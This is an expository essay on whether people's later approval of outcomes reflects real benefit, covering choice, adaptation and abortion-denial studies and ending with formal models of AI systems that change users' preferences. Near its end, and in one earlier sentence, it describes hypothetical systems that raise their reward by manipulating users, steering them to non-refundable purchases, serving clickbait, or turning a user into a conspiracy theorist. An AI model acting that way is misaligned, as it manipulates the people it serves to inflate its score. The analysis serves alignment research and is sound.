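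In a second experiment, students therefore learned the rules only after choosing. They ranked nine art posters and chose between their third and fourth favourites. The experimenter then told them either that they could exchange the poster at any time in the next month or that they couldn't exchange it. Fifteen minutes later, after writing about the posters, the students ranked them again. The chosen poster had risen by 0.71 places among the 14 students who couldn't exchange it and had barely moved among the 15 who could. The difference was about 0.8 standard deviations and only just reached statistical significance.

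Care in choosing can't explain this. Nor can ordinary discovery, because both groups had the same posters in front of them for the same time. But the groups may have looked at the posters differently. Gilbert and Ebert suggest that someone who can still return a small sports car keeps asking whether it is too cramped, while a committed owner enjoys how snug it feels. The owner may notice real virtues that the other driver misses, but she is no longer looking for faults.

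For a hedonist, the students who couldn't swap may have done better, because they enjoyed their prints more. But their enjoyment doesn't show that they had kept the better print. The 17-point scale also compared the two prints, so it can't show whether students had grown fonder of the one they kept or, as Elster would predict, had come to like the unavailable one less.

When Gilbert and Ebert described the poster experiment to 89 other students, 66% said they would rather be in the version that allowed exchanges. People therefore prefer to be able to change their minds, although this seems to make them less satisfied. An assistant trained on later satisfaction could raise its score by steering users towards purchases without refunds, even though most users would have wanted the option of a refund.

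### Restrictions that are certain and restrictions that might fail

People sometimes react to a restriction by wanting the forbidden thing more, which psychologists call reactance. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, proposed that people rationalise a restriction if it is certain and resist it if it might still fail. They use "rationalise" to mean coming to see something in its best light, and cite Elster's work as an example of research on this.

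In the first experiment, 76 students read that experts thought lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. A control group read nothing more. A second group also read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. A third read that it would take effect if most officials voted for it, which they probably would. On a seven-point scale of support and annoyance, students who thought the law was certain were more favourable than the control group, and students who thought it was only probable were less favourable. Only frequent drivers showed these effects clearly, with standardised coefficients of 0.41 for the certain law and −0.40 for the uncertain one.

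The students could have taken the law's certainty as a sign that it was a good law. To check this, Laurin and colleagues asked 258 Americans to read about a ban on using a phone while driving, either in the United States or in India. If people were judging the law by its certainty, certainty should have affected both groups, but it affected only those who read about the United States. They considered using a phone while driving less important if the ban was certain and more important if officials might reject it, even when the chance of rejection was small. The interaction between certainty and country accounted for roughly 9% of the variation in answers.

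Reactance can therefore make regret misleading, as Elster's counteradaptive preferences can. A person who is still fighting an outcome may value what she lost more than she did when she had it. If Ruth had heard in the spring that the school might advertise again, her longing for the post could have been partly reactance. A complaint she made while she might still get the post would then be weaker evidence than one she still made after it had gone for good.

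Laurin, Kay and colleagues (2013), in *Response to restrictive policies*, found that people responded favourably to restrictive policies when nobody drew their attention to the restriction, and also when someone did but they had little mental capacity to spare. A survey that asks people what they had to give up may therefore get less contented answers than one that asks how things are going.

Nobody in these experiments had lived under the new law, but Laurin (2018), in *Inaugurating Rationalization*, followed real changes, including a ban on plastic water bottles in San Francisco, new smoking restrictions in Ontario and the start of Donald Trump's presidency. People already expected each change, so they learned little when it took effect. Yet they viewed it more favourably then than while they were waiting for it. Laurin told the Association for Psychological Science, in *People Rationalize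 Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*, that people then "immediately start to find ways of twisting our perceptions" to feel better.

The speed of the change is the best evidence against discovery, because San Franciscans could hardly have learned much about life without bottled water by the time the ban began. But Laurin couldn't choose which cities had a ban, so something else happening at the same time, such as favourable news coverage, could have contributed. The size of the shift in opinion also varies. The Association for Psychological Science notes, in *Dreading Congestion Pricing?*, that American support for abortion rights rose in the year after the Supreme Court's decision in Roe v. Wade, while the court's ruling on same-sex marriage produced a smaller shift. Over a year, people can also find out what a policy does, so these longer changes may include some discovery.

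### Defending a choice one did not make

People can also approve of an outcome they have just rejected. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* describes a 2005 experiment in which Petter Johansson and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. The researchers then handed people the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In some trials, they secretly handed over the rejected photograph instead.

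Most of the swaps went unnoticed, and people explained why they had picked a face that they hadn't picked. Researchers call this choice blindness. According to *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, explanations for swapped faces did not differ significantly from explanations for real choices in features such as certainty, detail and emotion. *Magic on the Menu* describes a supermarket version in which shoppers tasted two jams or teas, then tasted what they thought was their favourite again. The experimenters had turned a double-ended jar upside down, so this last taste came from the one they had rejected.

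The mistake can affect what people want afterwards. When Johansson's team had participants choose again from the same pairs of faces, the participants became more likely to pick the face they had first rejected and then defended. Izuma and Murayama count this among the well-designed studies that support a real change of preference. The artefact in Brehm's method can't explain the result, because people moved towards the face they had originally rejected.

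*How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* offers an explanation close to Bem's. People have little direct access to what drives their choices, so they infer their preferences from what they seem to have chosen, even if they did not actually choose it.

Choice blindness makes it harder to rely on the reasons that Colburn's test brings out, because even a fluent and specific reason may have played no part in the choice. Other people can still check some reasons, such as Ruth's free evenings, but they have much less to check when someone says she likes a face for its kind eyes.

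The experiments probably exaggerate how easily people lose track of what they want. Two faces of similar appeal are easy to confuse, and little depends on which one a person prefers. Ruth would notice if she were given the teaching job instead of the one she chose. She is more likely to misremember how she compared the two jobs before choosing, particularly if her assistant's summary of the decision favours the one she took.

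### Arguing for a view one rejects

Another classic experiment on dissonance theory did badly in a large replication. In the induced-compliance method, a researcher gets people to write an essay in favour of something they oppose, such as higher tuition fees. The researcher stresses to people in the high-choice condition that they are free to refuse, and just tells those in the low-choice condition to write it. According to the theory, people who feel free have no outside excuse for what they wrote, so they should ease their discomfort by moving towards the view in the essay.

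Earlier studies seemed to support this strongly. Croyle and Cooper's 1983 experiment, about banning alcohol on a campus, found an effect of 2.40 standard deviations, but had only ten people in each condition. Meta-analyses of the method found average effects of 0.81 and 0.51. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) repeated a version of Croyle and Cooper's experiment in 39 laboratories across 19 countries, with 4,898 participants. Some wrote an essay against their own view with a high degree of choice about doing so, some wrote one with little choice, and others wrote a neutral essay with a high degree of choice.

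Stressing the freedom to refuse made no significant difference to people's attitudes. This result held when the team varied which participants they excluded and how they measured attitudes. However, people who argued against their own view ended up with different attitudes from people who wrote the neutral essay.

The second result suggests that arguing for something can change a person's attitude whether or not she felt free to refuse. She may persuade herself with her own arguments, some of which may be good. A defender of dissonance theory could reply that people in the low-choice condition also felt free to refuse, so both groups felt the discomfort. An average over many countries could also hide cultural differences, and *Influence of Self-Construal and Culture on Cognitive Dissonance* sets out a plan to look for them in the same data.

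The failed replication makes dissonance a less secure explanation for later approval, but it doesn't invalidate the corrected free-choice results, which come from a different method. It also suggests an ordinary way approval could grow. Ruth has spent a year telling friends and relatives why she went into insurance. Each time, she had to think of points in its favour, and she rarely had reason to think of any in favour of the school.

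### From posters to jobs

Suppose choosing a job, or being stuck with one, raises people's liking for it by as much as liking rose in these experiments. As before, 80% of well-served people and 20% of badly served people would approve before any adaptation. Assume that liking follows a bell curve among the well served and among the badly served, that people approve if their liking passes a fixed level, and that everyone's liking rises by the same amount.

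| Rise in liking, in standard deviations | Well served who approve | Badly served who approve | Approval ratio | Disapproval ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 20% | 4 | 4 |
| 0.26 (four corrected studies) | 86% | 28% | 3.1 | 5.3 |
| 0.40 (43 corrected studies) | 89% | 33% | 2.7 | 6.3 |
| 0.80 (posters without exchange) | 95% | 48% | 2.0 | 10 |

If liking rose by 0.40, approval would raise a 50% probability that someone was well served to 73%, instead of 80%. Approval would be appreciably weaker evidence, but still useful. Regret would become stronger evidence, whereas its strength did not change when an equal share of disapprovers in both groups came to approve. This is because a small rise in liking wins over people who were only mildly dissatisfied, including most of the well-served people who disapproved, so those who still feel regret are mainly the badly served.

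The conversion is rough because the experimenters' standard deviations mostly describe how much people's changes in rating vary, which may be quite different from how much people vary in their liking for a job. The 80% and 20% are still invented. The experimenters had no independent measure of which poster or photograph was better for a person, so they could show that irreversibility raised liking, but not how well liking indicated the better outcome in the first place.

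Higher stakes could strengthen or weaken the effect. A person who has given up a career has more to justify than one who has given up a poster, and Chen and Risen found a clearer effect when students knew that they would receive the print they chose. But a person in a bad job also keeps getting new evidence that it is bad. Laurin and colleagues suspect that people would not rationalise some restrictions, however certain those restrictions were, such as a government's announcement that it will arrange all marriages.

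The short delays are another obstacle. Students re-ranked the posters after fifteen minutes, and the last photograph ratings came after eleven days. One follow-up lasted much longer. PsyPost's *Our preferences change to reflect the choices we make* reports that people still gave higher ratings to holiday destinations three years after choosing them, but only if they had made the choice themselves. Izuma and Murayama doubt that this shows a lasting effect of choice. The comparison choices were made three years after the original ones, so they may have contained a different amount of random error, and the follow-up's researchers reported no significant difference from that comparison at three years.

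Experimenters could follow people for longer, but they couldn't randomly assign anyone to lose a limb or a career. To study outcomes that serious, researchers have to compare groups they didn't assign, such as patients whose condition is permanent and patients who may still recover.

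## People after illness, disability and other life events

Household panels, which are surveys that interview the same people every year, let researchers study serious events without assigning them to anyone. Over a decade or two, some of those people lose a job, a spouse or their health. Researchers can then compare each person's satisfaction before and after the event.

In the most famous early study, from 1978, the psychologist Philip Brickman and his colleagues interviewed 22 lottery winners, 29 people paralysed in accidents, and a comparison group. The winners were not significantly happier than the comparison group, and the accident victims were less happy but far from miserable. The study helped to spread the idea that people adapt to almost anything. But the team interviewed people only after the event, so nobody knows how happy they had been before it. Jennifer Gilbert, in *Adaptation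 to disability*, notes that the more optimistic studies of disability treated a high level of reported well-being as a return to the original level. If a man rates his life at 7 out of 10 after a spinal injury but would have said 9 the year before, he has lost a good deal, even though he sounds content.

### How far satisfaction recovers

The psychologist Richard Lucas used German and British panel surveys to follow 951 people for several years before and after they acquired a long-term disability. Their life satisfaction fell by between 0.40 and 1.27 standard deviations, depending on the survey and the severity of the disability, and then hardly recovered. The economists Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee, who also used British panel data, found more adaptation, estimating that people regained about half of the lost satisfaction after a moderate disability and about 30% after a severe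 one. The researchers probably reached different results because they defined disability and modelled recovery differently, but in both sets of estimates the average person does not return to their earlier level of satisfaction.

In 15 years of German panel data, Lucas and his colleagues also found that people who lost their jobs became much less satisfied and recovered only partly, even after they found new work. The satisfaction of widows and widowers in the same panel fell further at first but recovered better, approaching its old level after seven or eight years. The economist Andrew Clark and others later analyzed the German data and detected no lasting effect of widowhood or divorce, but they found little sign that unemployed men got used to being out of work. A 2012 meta-analysis by Maike Luhmann and colleagues, which combined longitudinal studies of about 66,000 people, confirmed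 that the course of recovery varies by event. It also differs between mood and life satisfaction, and most events affected life satisfaction more than mood.

People adapt to some illnesses more easily than others. In *Adaptation and illness severity*, Jølstad (2023) lists chronic pain, some mental illnesses, cancer and stroke among the conditions that people find hard to adapt to. Jølstad cites the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's explanation that people normally adapt to a constant situation by ceasing to pay attention to it, but pain and depression keep drawing their attention.

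No single correction for adaptation is right for every case. An analyst might estimate someone's initial loss of satisfaction by doubling the loss that remains years later. On Oswald and Powdthavee's figures, that would be about right for a moderate disability. It would overestimate the initial loss for a patient whose chronic pain is as bad for her as it was at the start, and it would show no initial loss for a widower whose satisfaction has fully recovered after ten years.

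Even when people's life satisfaction recovers completely, that does not mean they approve of what happened to them. A widow whose satisfaction has returned to its old level does not now think it was good that her husband died. Panel interviewers mostly ask people how satisfied they are with their lives, not how they judge what happened to them, and the answers can differ widely. Loewenstein and Ubel (2008), in *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility*, describe patients with a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which the bowel empties into a bag. Their moods were similar to those of people without colostomies, yet the median patient would have given up 15% of her remaining life to be rid of the colostomy. Many kidney patients on dialysis said they would give up more than half of their remaining lives for normal kidneys.

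A hedonist could reply that the patients overestimate how much happier they would be without the condition. Loewenstein and Ubel think instead that people care about things that mood measures leave out, such as the range of activities open to them. On either view, the patients' contentment had not made them prefer the condition. Sen had warned that people can be satisfied with a life without preferring it.

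### Why patients rate their conditions higher than the public does

The question about giving up part of one's life is called a time trade-off. Researchers ask a person to imagine living for a further time T with a condition, and then ask how much of that time, x, she would give up to spend the rest in full health. The value of the condition is

value = (T − x) / T

where 1 stands for full health and 0 for death. Loewenstein and Ubel's colostomy patients had 120 imaginary months and gave up a median of 18, which implies a value of 102/120, or 0.85.

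Healthy people who imagine having a condition usually rate life with it lower than patients do. Graham (2021), in *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, reports similar gaps for cancer, stroke, arthritis, cerebral palsy and other conditions. Many people with serious disabilities report a good or excellent quality of life, which researchers have called a "disability paradox". Barnes would say this is a paradox only if we already assume that their lives go badly.

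Patients may overstate their happiness when they know that researchers are interested in their illness. Loewenstein and Ubel's team telephoned people with Parkinson's disease and told half of them that the call came from the clinic that treated them. They told the other half only that a local university was surveying people in the area. The two groups reported the same average life satisfaction.

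Patients may also have recalibrated, meaning that they now use the rating scale differently. To check, the team asked people with diabetes or emphysema, and people without, to rate 26 other circumstances, including dandruff, an unpleasant boss and quadriplegia. If patients had just become more generous raters, they would have rated these circumstances higher too, but they did not. They also ranked their own illness as less serious relative to the other circumstances than healthy people did. Loewenstein and Ubel found recalibration elsewhere, since older people mean something different by "perfect health" than younger people do, but concluded that it could not explain the whole gap.

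Better evidence that patients really adapt comes from a study of dialysis patients and healthy people. For a week, both groups carried handheld computers that beeped at random times, and they recorded their mood at each beep. The two groups' moods differed only slightly. Momentary reports don't depend on memory or on a person's theory about how her life is going, so they are harder to dismiss than a general rating of happiness.

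Adaptation also seems to affect time trade-offs through people's mental health. In *Effect of adaptive abilities on utilities, direct or mediated by mental health?*, Peeters, Ranchor and colleagues (2010) interviewed 125 patients with rheumatoid arthritis and measured their optimism, self-esteem and sense of control over their lives. Patients who scored higher on these traits were willing to give up less time in exchange for perfect health. Once the researchers took account of physical and mental health, however, the traits no longer helped to predict patients' answers. This fits the idea that people who cope well feel better and therefore value their lives more. But the researchers measured everything at about the same time, so good mental health may have made patients optimistic rather than the other way round.

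Patients also know things that healthy people don't, such as which activities they can still manage, and they have learned skills that make other activities possible again. Healthy people tend to picture only what the condition would take away, a mistake that psychologists call the focusing illusion. Someone who imagines having a colostomy thinks about the bag and overlooks the many hours of an ordinary day when it would hardly matter.

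Healthy people also underestimate adaptation, but correcting that mistake doesn't close the gap between how they and patients value life with a disability. Loewenstein and Ubel's team had people recall good and bad events in their lives and consider how their feelings had changed since. Afterwards, people predicted a higher quality of life with paraplegia or an amputated leg. In a further experiment, the same exercise made no significant difference to how much of their remaining life they would give up to avoid paraplegia, a colostomy, an amputation or chronic pain. They seem to have accepted that they would be fairly happy with the condition but wanted to avoid it just as much.

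For some conditions, patients give lower ratings than the public does. *A Reversal in the Public/Patient Discrepancy* (Damschroder, Muroff and colleagues, 2005) reports this for pain. The researchers had expected healthy people to underestimate a condition that has no outward sign. Jølstad cites a similar finding for depression, although depressed people may take a gloomy view of whatever they rate. Neither adaptation nor the focusing illusion would explain the reversal, because both should lead patients to give higher ratings than the public. The result for pain therefore looks like discovery, since patients have learned how bad pain is.

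People who have a condition can still be poor at predicting how they will adapt to it. *Anticipated adaptation or scale recalibration?* followed 44 people with spinal cord injuries. On a scale from 0 to 1, they expected their health rating to rise by 0.16 between the first interview and the third, but it rose by only 0.06, which could have been chance. Peeters, Smith and colleagues found the same pattern in two studies of people with new disabilities, who expected their well-being to improve more than it did. Unlike healthy people, who seem to expect too little adaptation, newly disabled people seem to expect too much. A patient's rating of how she is today therefore deserves more trust than her forecast of how she will feel in a year.

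### Whose ratings set the value of a treatment

Many health agencies measure the benefit of a treatment in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. A year in full health counts as one QALY, and a year in a condition valued at 0.6 counts as 0.6. The agency compares the cost of each extra QALY with what it is willing to pay, so a gap between patients' and the public's ratings of a condition can determine whether anyone gets the treatment.

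*Patient and general population values for luminal and perianal fistulising Crohn's disease* reports time trade-off values for the same described conditions from about 200 patients with Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the bowel, and 221 members of the public. For severe disease with fistulas, which are abnormal channels from the bowel to the skin, the patients' average value was 0.69 and the public's was 0.59. For mild disease with fistulas, both groups averaged 0.80.

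Suppose an agency pays up to £20,000 per QALY and is considering two treatments. One costs £30,000 and turns severe disease into mild disease for ten years. The other costs £130,000 and keeps someone with severe disease alive for ten more years without easing the disease.

| Treatment | QALYs gained, patients' values | QALYs gained, public's values | Cost per QALY, patients' values | Cost per QALY, public's values |
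|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eases severe disease | 1.1 | 2.1 | £27,300 | £14,300 |
| Extends life with severe disease | 6.9 | 5.9 | £18,800 | £22,000 |

Patients who have come to value their lives with a disease rate those lives more highly than the public does. This makes extending their lives look more worthwhile and curing the disease look less useful. An agency that used patients' values would therefore pay to extend life but not to relieve the disease, while one that used the public's values would do the opposite.

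Helgesson, Ernstsson and colleagues (2020), in *Whom should we ask?*, found that agencies differed on whose ratings of a health condition to use. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which evaluates treatments for England and Wales, recommended the public's, while Sweden's Dental and Pharmaceutical Benefits Agency preferred those of people who had the condition.

Helgesson and colleagues reviewed 82 publications that argued for using either patients' or the public's ratings of how bad a condition is. Much of the case for the public is that taxpayers fund the treatment and should decide how to spend the money. Helgesson and colleagues reply that this concerns who should set priorities, not how bad a condition is. Others worry that patients will exaggerate to get treatment. But patients usually rate their condition as less bad than the public does, which makes a cure seem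 less valuable to an agency considering it. Helgesson and colleagues conclude, with reservations, that patients are the more accurate source, mainly because they are better informed.

Jølstad argues that agencies should also count the relief that adaptation brings. Some countries give priority to the most severely ill, and Jølstad thinks a condition people can adapt to is less severe, other things being equal, because they suffer less from it. If an agency ignores adaptation, it will underestimate how badly off people with depression or chronic pain are compared with people whose conditions become easier to live with. Jølstad would assess adaptation for each illness as a whole, so a patient who happened to cope well would not lose priority. Sen's objection applies to resignation, which may reduce suffering without giving the patient what she needs. Jølstad can accept this, because the claim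 is only that less suffering is better in one respect, and the patient can still be badly off overall on a theory that counts other goods.

### Former and current colostomy patients

If patients rate their conditions higher because they are better informed, people who have recovered should agree with them, since recovery doesn't erase what they have learned. In *Misremembering colostomies?*, Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006) tested this with a postal survey of 95 people who still had colostomies and 100 who had regained normal bowel function after surgeons reversed theirs. They also surveyed 567 members of the public online. All three groups valued life with a colostomy by time trade-off.

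Former patients rated life with a colostomy much lower than current patients did, and about the same as people who had never had one. A lasting discovery about life with a colostomy can't explain this, because former patients would still have the benefit of it. Surgical reversal is an exit test, like the farm labourer's move back in Elster's example, and the current patients' favourable ratings seem to fail it.

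Smith and colleagues suggest that the former patients didn't remember the experience accurately. They may have relied instead on a general theory of how a colostomy affects a person's life, much like the public's. If so, current patients have learned something that former patients forgot, and current patients' ratings are the better guide to what living with a colostomy is like.

Studies that compare memories with earlier records show that this sometimes happens. *Breast cancer survivors' recollection of their quality of life* found that women remembered their earlier condition as worse than they had reported at the time on seven of ten measures. Their average score for carrying out everyday roles had been 72 out of 100, but they remembered it as 41. By contrast, *Agreement between retrospectively and contemporaneously collected patient-reported outcome measures (PROMs)* found that hip and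 knee replacement patients remembered their health before surgery almost exactly as they had reported it.

Former colostomy patients may have correctly remembered what living with a colostomy was like. Their colostomies had all been reversible, whereas many current patients presumably had permanent ones. If a colostomy is harder to live with while waiting for a reversal, the two groups had different experiences. The survey can't rule this out because it compared different people rather than the same people before and after a reversal.

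### Permanent and reversible colostomies

Three years later, members of the same research team found that waiting does seem to make a difference. In *Happily Hopeless*, Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues followed patients who had just received a colostomy or an ileostomy, a similar opening from the small intestine. Of the 71 patients analysed, 30 had a permanent opening and 41 had one that surgeons might later reverse. Which kind a patient gets depends mostly on anatomy, so the researchers thought it unlikely to be related to temperament.

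Patients filled in questionnaires one week, one month and six months after leaving hospital. They rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with statements about their lives. They also placed themselves on a ladder from 0 (the worst possible life for them) to 10 (the best).

| | One week | Six months |
|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction (1–7), permanent | 4.06 | 4.52 |
| Life satisfaction (1–7), reversible | 4.44 | 3.95 |
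| Ladder (0–10), permanent | 5.57 | 6.89 |
| Ladder (0–10), reversible | 5.80 | 5.29 |

Patients with permanent openings became more satisfied, and patients with reversible ones didn't. The difference between the two trends was statistically significant on both measures. Symptoms don't explain the difference, since both groups reported similar problems, such as leaks, and both found them more bothersome over time.

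Smith and colleagues suggest several reasons why hope might make it harder to adapt. Accepting a loss is painful, and people may put it off while they might not have to. They may not want to make the effort to adjust to something temporary. They also have a better future to compare the present with. Gilbert and Ebert found the same pattern with posters that students couldn't exchange, but Smith and colleagues found it after major surgery and over six months.

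Both groups had lived with the same device for the same time, so they had similar opportunities to learn what it was like. Discovery is therefore unlikely to explain the difference between them, which also counts against the idea that people adapt to hardship through exposure alone. The groups differed in whether patients expected the hardship to end. The study shows less clearly what that expectation changed. The top of the ladder was the best possible life *for them*, and a patient who expects a reversal can imagine a better top than one who doesn't. Patients with permanent openings may therefore have moved up the ladder partly because they had lowered their idea of the best life they could have. The gain was larger on the ladder than on the other scale, which fits this explanation, though people can also lower their idea of a satisfactory life.

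The study was also small. Only 45 patients were still responding at six months, and the researchers excluded scores from those whose openings surgeons had already reversed. That left 33 people with usable answers at both the start and the end, 14 of whom had reversible openings. The same trends appeared in these 33, so dropout alone doesn't explain them. But the 14 were still waiting for a reversal after six months. Some may have expected to be free of the bag by then, so their unhappiness may have come from disappointment rather than hope.

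Cancer could have contributed too. It was a reason for surgery for 18 of the 30 patients with permanent openings but only 7 of the other 41. *Psychosocial effects and quality of life after stoma surgery*, a review of interview studies, describes patients who came to see the opening as something they had to accept to survive and felt they had a second chance. Someone with cancer might well be more satisfied after six months because she was still alive. Smith and colleagues adjusted for the reason for surgery, but they had too few patients for the adjustment to rule out an effect of cancer.

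Smith and colleagues point out that almost nobody would prefer a permanent disability to a temporary one, yet judging the two operations by patients' satisfaction at six months would favor the permanent one. The researchers did not ask patients to judge the operation. They even left out the closest questionnaire item, "If I could live my life over, I would change nothing", because they worried that it would have a special meaning for people with a new disability. So the patients with permanent openings had grown more content, but they may still have wished for reversible ones.

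### Women denied abortions

Interviewers in the Turnaway Study did ask people whether they still wanted the alternative. The demographer Diana Greene Foster led the study, which recruited women who sought abortions at 30 US clinics between 2008 and 2010. *Perceived abortion stigma and psychological well-being over five years* describes two of the study's groups: 452 women who obtained an abortion in the two weeks before the clinic's limit, and 231 whom clinics turned away. Interviewers spoke to the women up to eleven times over five years.

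Foster and her co-authors argue in a commentary, *The Turnaway Study*, that comparing women who got the abortion they asked for with women who did not comes close to random assignment, because the two groups were similar beforehand. The groups' credit records had also been similar for three years before the women sought abortions. The researchers therefore attribute later differences between the groups to whether the women got the abortion.

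The researchers asked women who had been unable to get an abortion whether they still wished they could have had one. Snyder (2024), who directs the anti-abortion organisation Secular Pro-Life, quotes the answers. The table shows these answers alongside how the women's finances compared with those of women who had abortions.

| Time of interview | Still wished they could have had the abortion, or didn't know | Finances compared with women who had abortions |
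|---|---|---|
| One week after denial | 65% | Similar beforehand |
| First interview after the birth | 12% | Worse: at six months, more unemployment, public assistance and poverty |
| Around the child's first birthday | 7% | Worse on measures such as unpaid debts |
| Five years | 4% | Similar employment and incomes |

The financial harm from being denied an abortion lasted longer than the wish for one. Miller, Wherry and Foster (2023), in *The Economic Consequences of Being Denied an Abortion*, used credit reports covering ten years and found a large rise in financial distress that continued for several years after the denial, but no change in how much women borrowed. Snyder, describing the same research, writes that the differences in financial distress had faded about three years into the study.

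The health results are mixed. ANSIRH, the research group at the University of California, San Francisco, that ran the study, reports lasting harm to the physical health of women denied an abortion, based on the women's own reports. Snyder quotes Foster's book on the study as finding no long-term differences in depression, anxiety, self-esteem or life satisfaction. Eighteen months after the birth, 91% of women denied an abortion had bonded normally with the child, compared with 97% of women who had an abortion and then a child later.

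Snyder and Foster disagree about what the 4% means. For Snyder, it shows that nearly all the women came to see what had happened as positive, while their finances recovered and they loved their children. Snyder adds that the researchers treat women's contentment with their abortions as a sound judgment but contentment after a denial as a way of coping, and sees nothing in the survey questions to justify the difference. Foster wrote in a letter to the *New York Times* that "most women denied abortions eventually reconcile themselves to parenting", but that the study's most important findings lay elsewhere. On this reading, the women adapted to something they had tried to avoid, and the financial and health results show how being denied an abortion harmed them.

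The women's answers fit both readings. A woman who expected to resent her child and found that she loved him has learned something she didn't know when she went to the clinic, which supports Snyder. But the interviewers came close to asking her to wish she had never had her child, and, as Harman argued, a mother can reasonably refuse to do that even if her life would have gone better without the child.

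Women who had abortions were at least as sure of the outcome. Five years later, 99% said the decision had been right for them, up from 97.5% a week after the abortion. Snyder is right that if we discount women's answers because they are living with an outcome they can't reverse, we should do so for both groups. The answers of the women who had abortions had hardly changed, so we don't need adaptation to explain them, whereas most of the women denied an abortion had changed their minds. But a steady preference can be mistaken, and the women who had abortions had no experience of raising the child they might have had. Nearly all the women in both groups endorsed what had happened to them, so their endorsements can't show which outcome was better for these women.

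Comparing the two groups on the same measures is more informative. These comparisons show either no lasting difference or better outcomes for the women who had abortions, particularly financially in the first few years. They leave out the value to mothers of the child they now have, which many would put first. The study can't determine how much weight that should have against several years of debt. This evidence also doesn't address the moral status of the fetus, on which much of the wider dispute about abortion depends.

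The 4% is uncertain. The analysis of the women's feelings began with only 161 women who had been denied abortions, and NEJM Journal Watch reports that over five years the study's health analysis lost half of the women who gave birth. If the analysis of feelings also lost half, and 20% of the women who dropped out still wished they had had an abortion, the true figure would be about 12%.

Some of the women had also had mixed feelings from the start. According to the Guttmacher Institute, a research organisation that supports abortion rights, 50% felt regret and 49% felt relief a week after clinics turned them away. About a third already said they no longer wished for the abortion, before they could have learned much about motherhood. The largest change came between then and the first interview after the birth, and the researchers found that women's feelings became more positive as they bonded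 with their babies.

Women who placed the baby for adoption reported more negative feelings about being denied an abortion than women who were raising the child. Neither group could undo the denial, so irreversibility alone doesn't seem to have been enough to reconcile women to it. The difference suggests that daily life with a particular child did much to change how the women raising children felt. But giving up a baby is painful in itself, and women who chose adoption may have had less support or been in greater difficulty before the birth.

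## Formal models of preferences that change with outcomes

Most of the women denied abortions in Foster's study judged the outcome differently a few years later than they had when the clinic turned them away. A survey can record both judgments, but anyone who wants to act on them has to decide which one counts. AI developers face the same decision when they train a system on people's judgments, because the score they maximise depends on when people give it. Anyone who builds a formal model of changing preferences has to make that decision explicit.

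### A decision process with a changing judge

Researchers usually model an AI system's choices as a Markov decision process. The world is in some state, the system takes an action, the world moves to a new state with some probability, and a fixed reward function scores the step. Carroll and colleagues let the person's preferences change too. Their dynamic-reward version has five parts:

- sₜ, the state of the world at step t
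- aₜ, the system's action at that step
- θₜ, the person's preference state, which fixes how she evaluates outcomes at that step
- R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), the score that a person in preference state θ would give the step
- T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ), the probability of each combination of next world and next preference state, given the current ones and the action.

One action can change both the world and the preferences of the person who judges it. Someone in one preference state can also score steps she took in another, so a single event may have several scores.

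The preference state includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences. Carroll and colleagues define it broadly because methods that learn from human feedback pick up all of these together, so the model doesn't separate discovery from adaptation. θ changes both when Ruth learns that insurance work is sociable and when she comes to like teaching less because the school has filled its post.

Over H steps, a designer could add up the scores in at least three ways:

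real-time reward = Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

initial reward = Σ R_θ₀(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

final reward = Σ R_θ_H(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

Each sum runs from step 0 to step H − 1. For Ruth's year at the insurer, the real-time objective scores each month by the preferences she had during that month. The initial objective scores all twelve months by the preferences she had when she left the bookshop. The final objective scores them by the preferences she has at the end, when someone asks her whether the job was right.

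### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Carroll and colleagues illustrate the difference with a man called Bob. At each step, a system can show him conspiracy theories, which makes him a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one, or leave him alone, which returns him to his natural state. In each state, Bob scores these actions as follows.

| | System leaves him alone | System shows him conspiracy theories |
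|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

Bob starts in his natural state. The next table compares a system that always leaves him alone with one that shows him conspiracy theories at every step.

| Objective | One step, left alone | One step, influenced | Three steps, left alone | Three steps, influenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | 10 | −100 | 30 | 100 |
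| Initial | 10 | −100 | 30 | −300 |
| Final | 10 | 100 | 30 | 300 |

Under the real-time objective, natural Bob scores the first conspiracy theory at −100, and influenced Bob scores the next two at 100 each, for a total of 100. Influencing him scores higher than leaving him alone only over three or more steps, because over two steps influence totals 0 and leaving him alone totals 20.

The final objective favours influence even over a single step. Bob gives his score after he has become a conspiracy theorist, and he gives 100 to the action that made him one. The −100 that natural Bob would give the same action isn't counted. If the system had left him alone, he would have approved of that too, with a score of 10. Since Bob approves either way, his approval has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence of which action served him.

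Waiting longer before asking people to judge an outcome can reveal delayed harm. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which raises a user's reward now but leaves her disillusioned with later recommendations. A system that optimizes only for immediate reward will serve clickbait, while one that optimizes over a longer horizon can learn to avoid it. In Bob's case, however, a longer horizon only gives the system more time to collect reward after converting him.

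The initial objective protects natural Bob's preferences, but it would also protect mistaken ones. If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when the designer recorded his preferences, the system would work to keep him one and would convert him back if he changed. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. The initial objective can also make someone miserable for the sake of an old ambition. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate being one. An assistant that serves his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, although he now scores every step at −10. The objective doesn't count his regret, even though it would be good evidence that something had gone wrong.

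### When the judge becomes more generous

Adding scores from different preference states assumes that the scores use the same scale. To show how this can go wrong, Carroll and colleagues describe a case in which a system's action puts or keeps a person in an altered state, while inaction returns her to her ordinary one.

| | System does nothing | System acts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary state | 5 | 0 |
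| Altered state | 25 | 20 |

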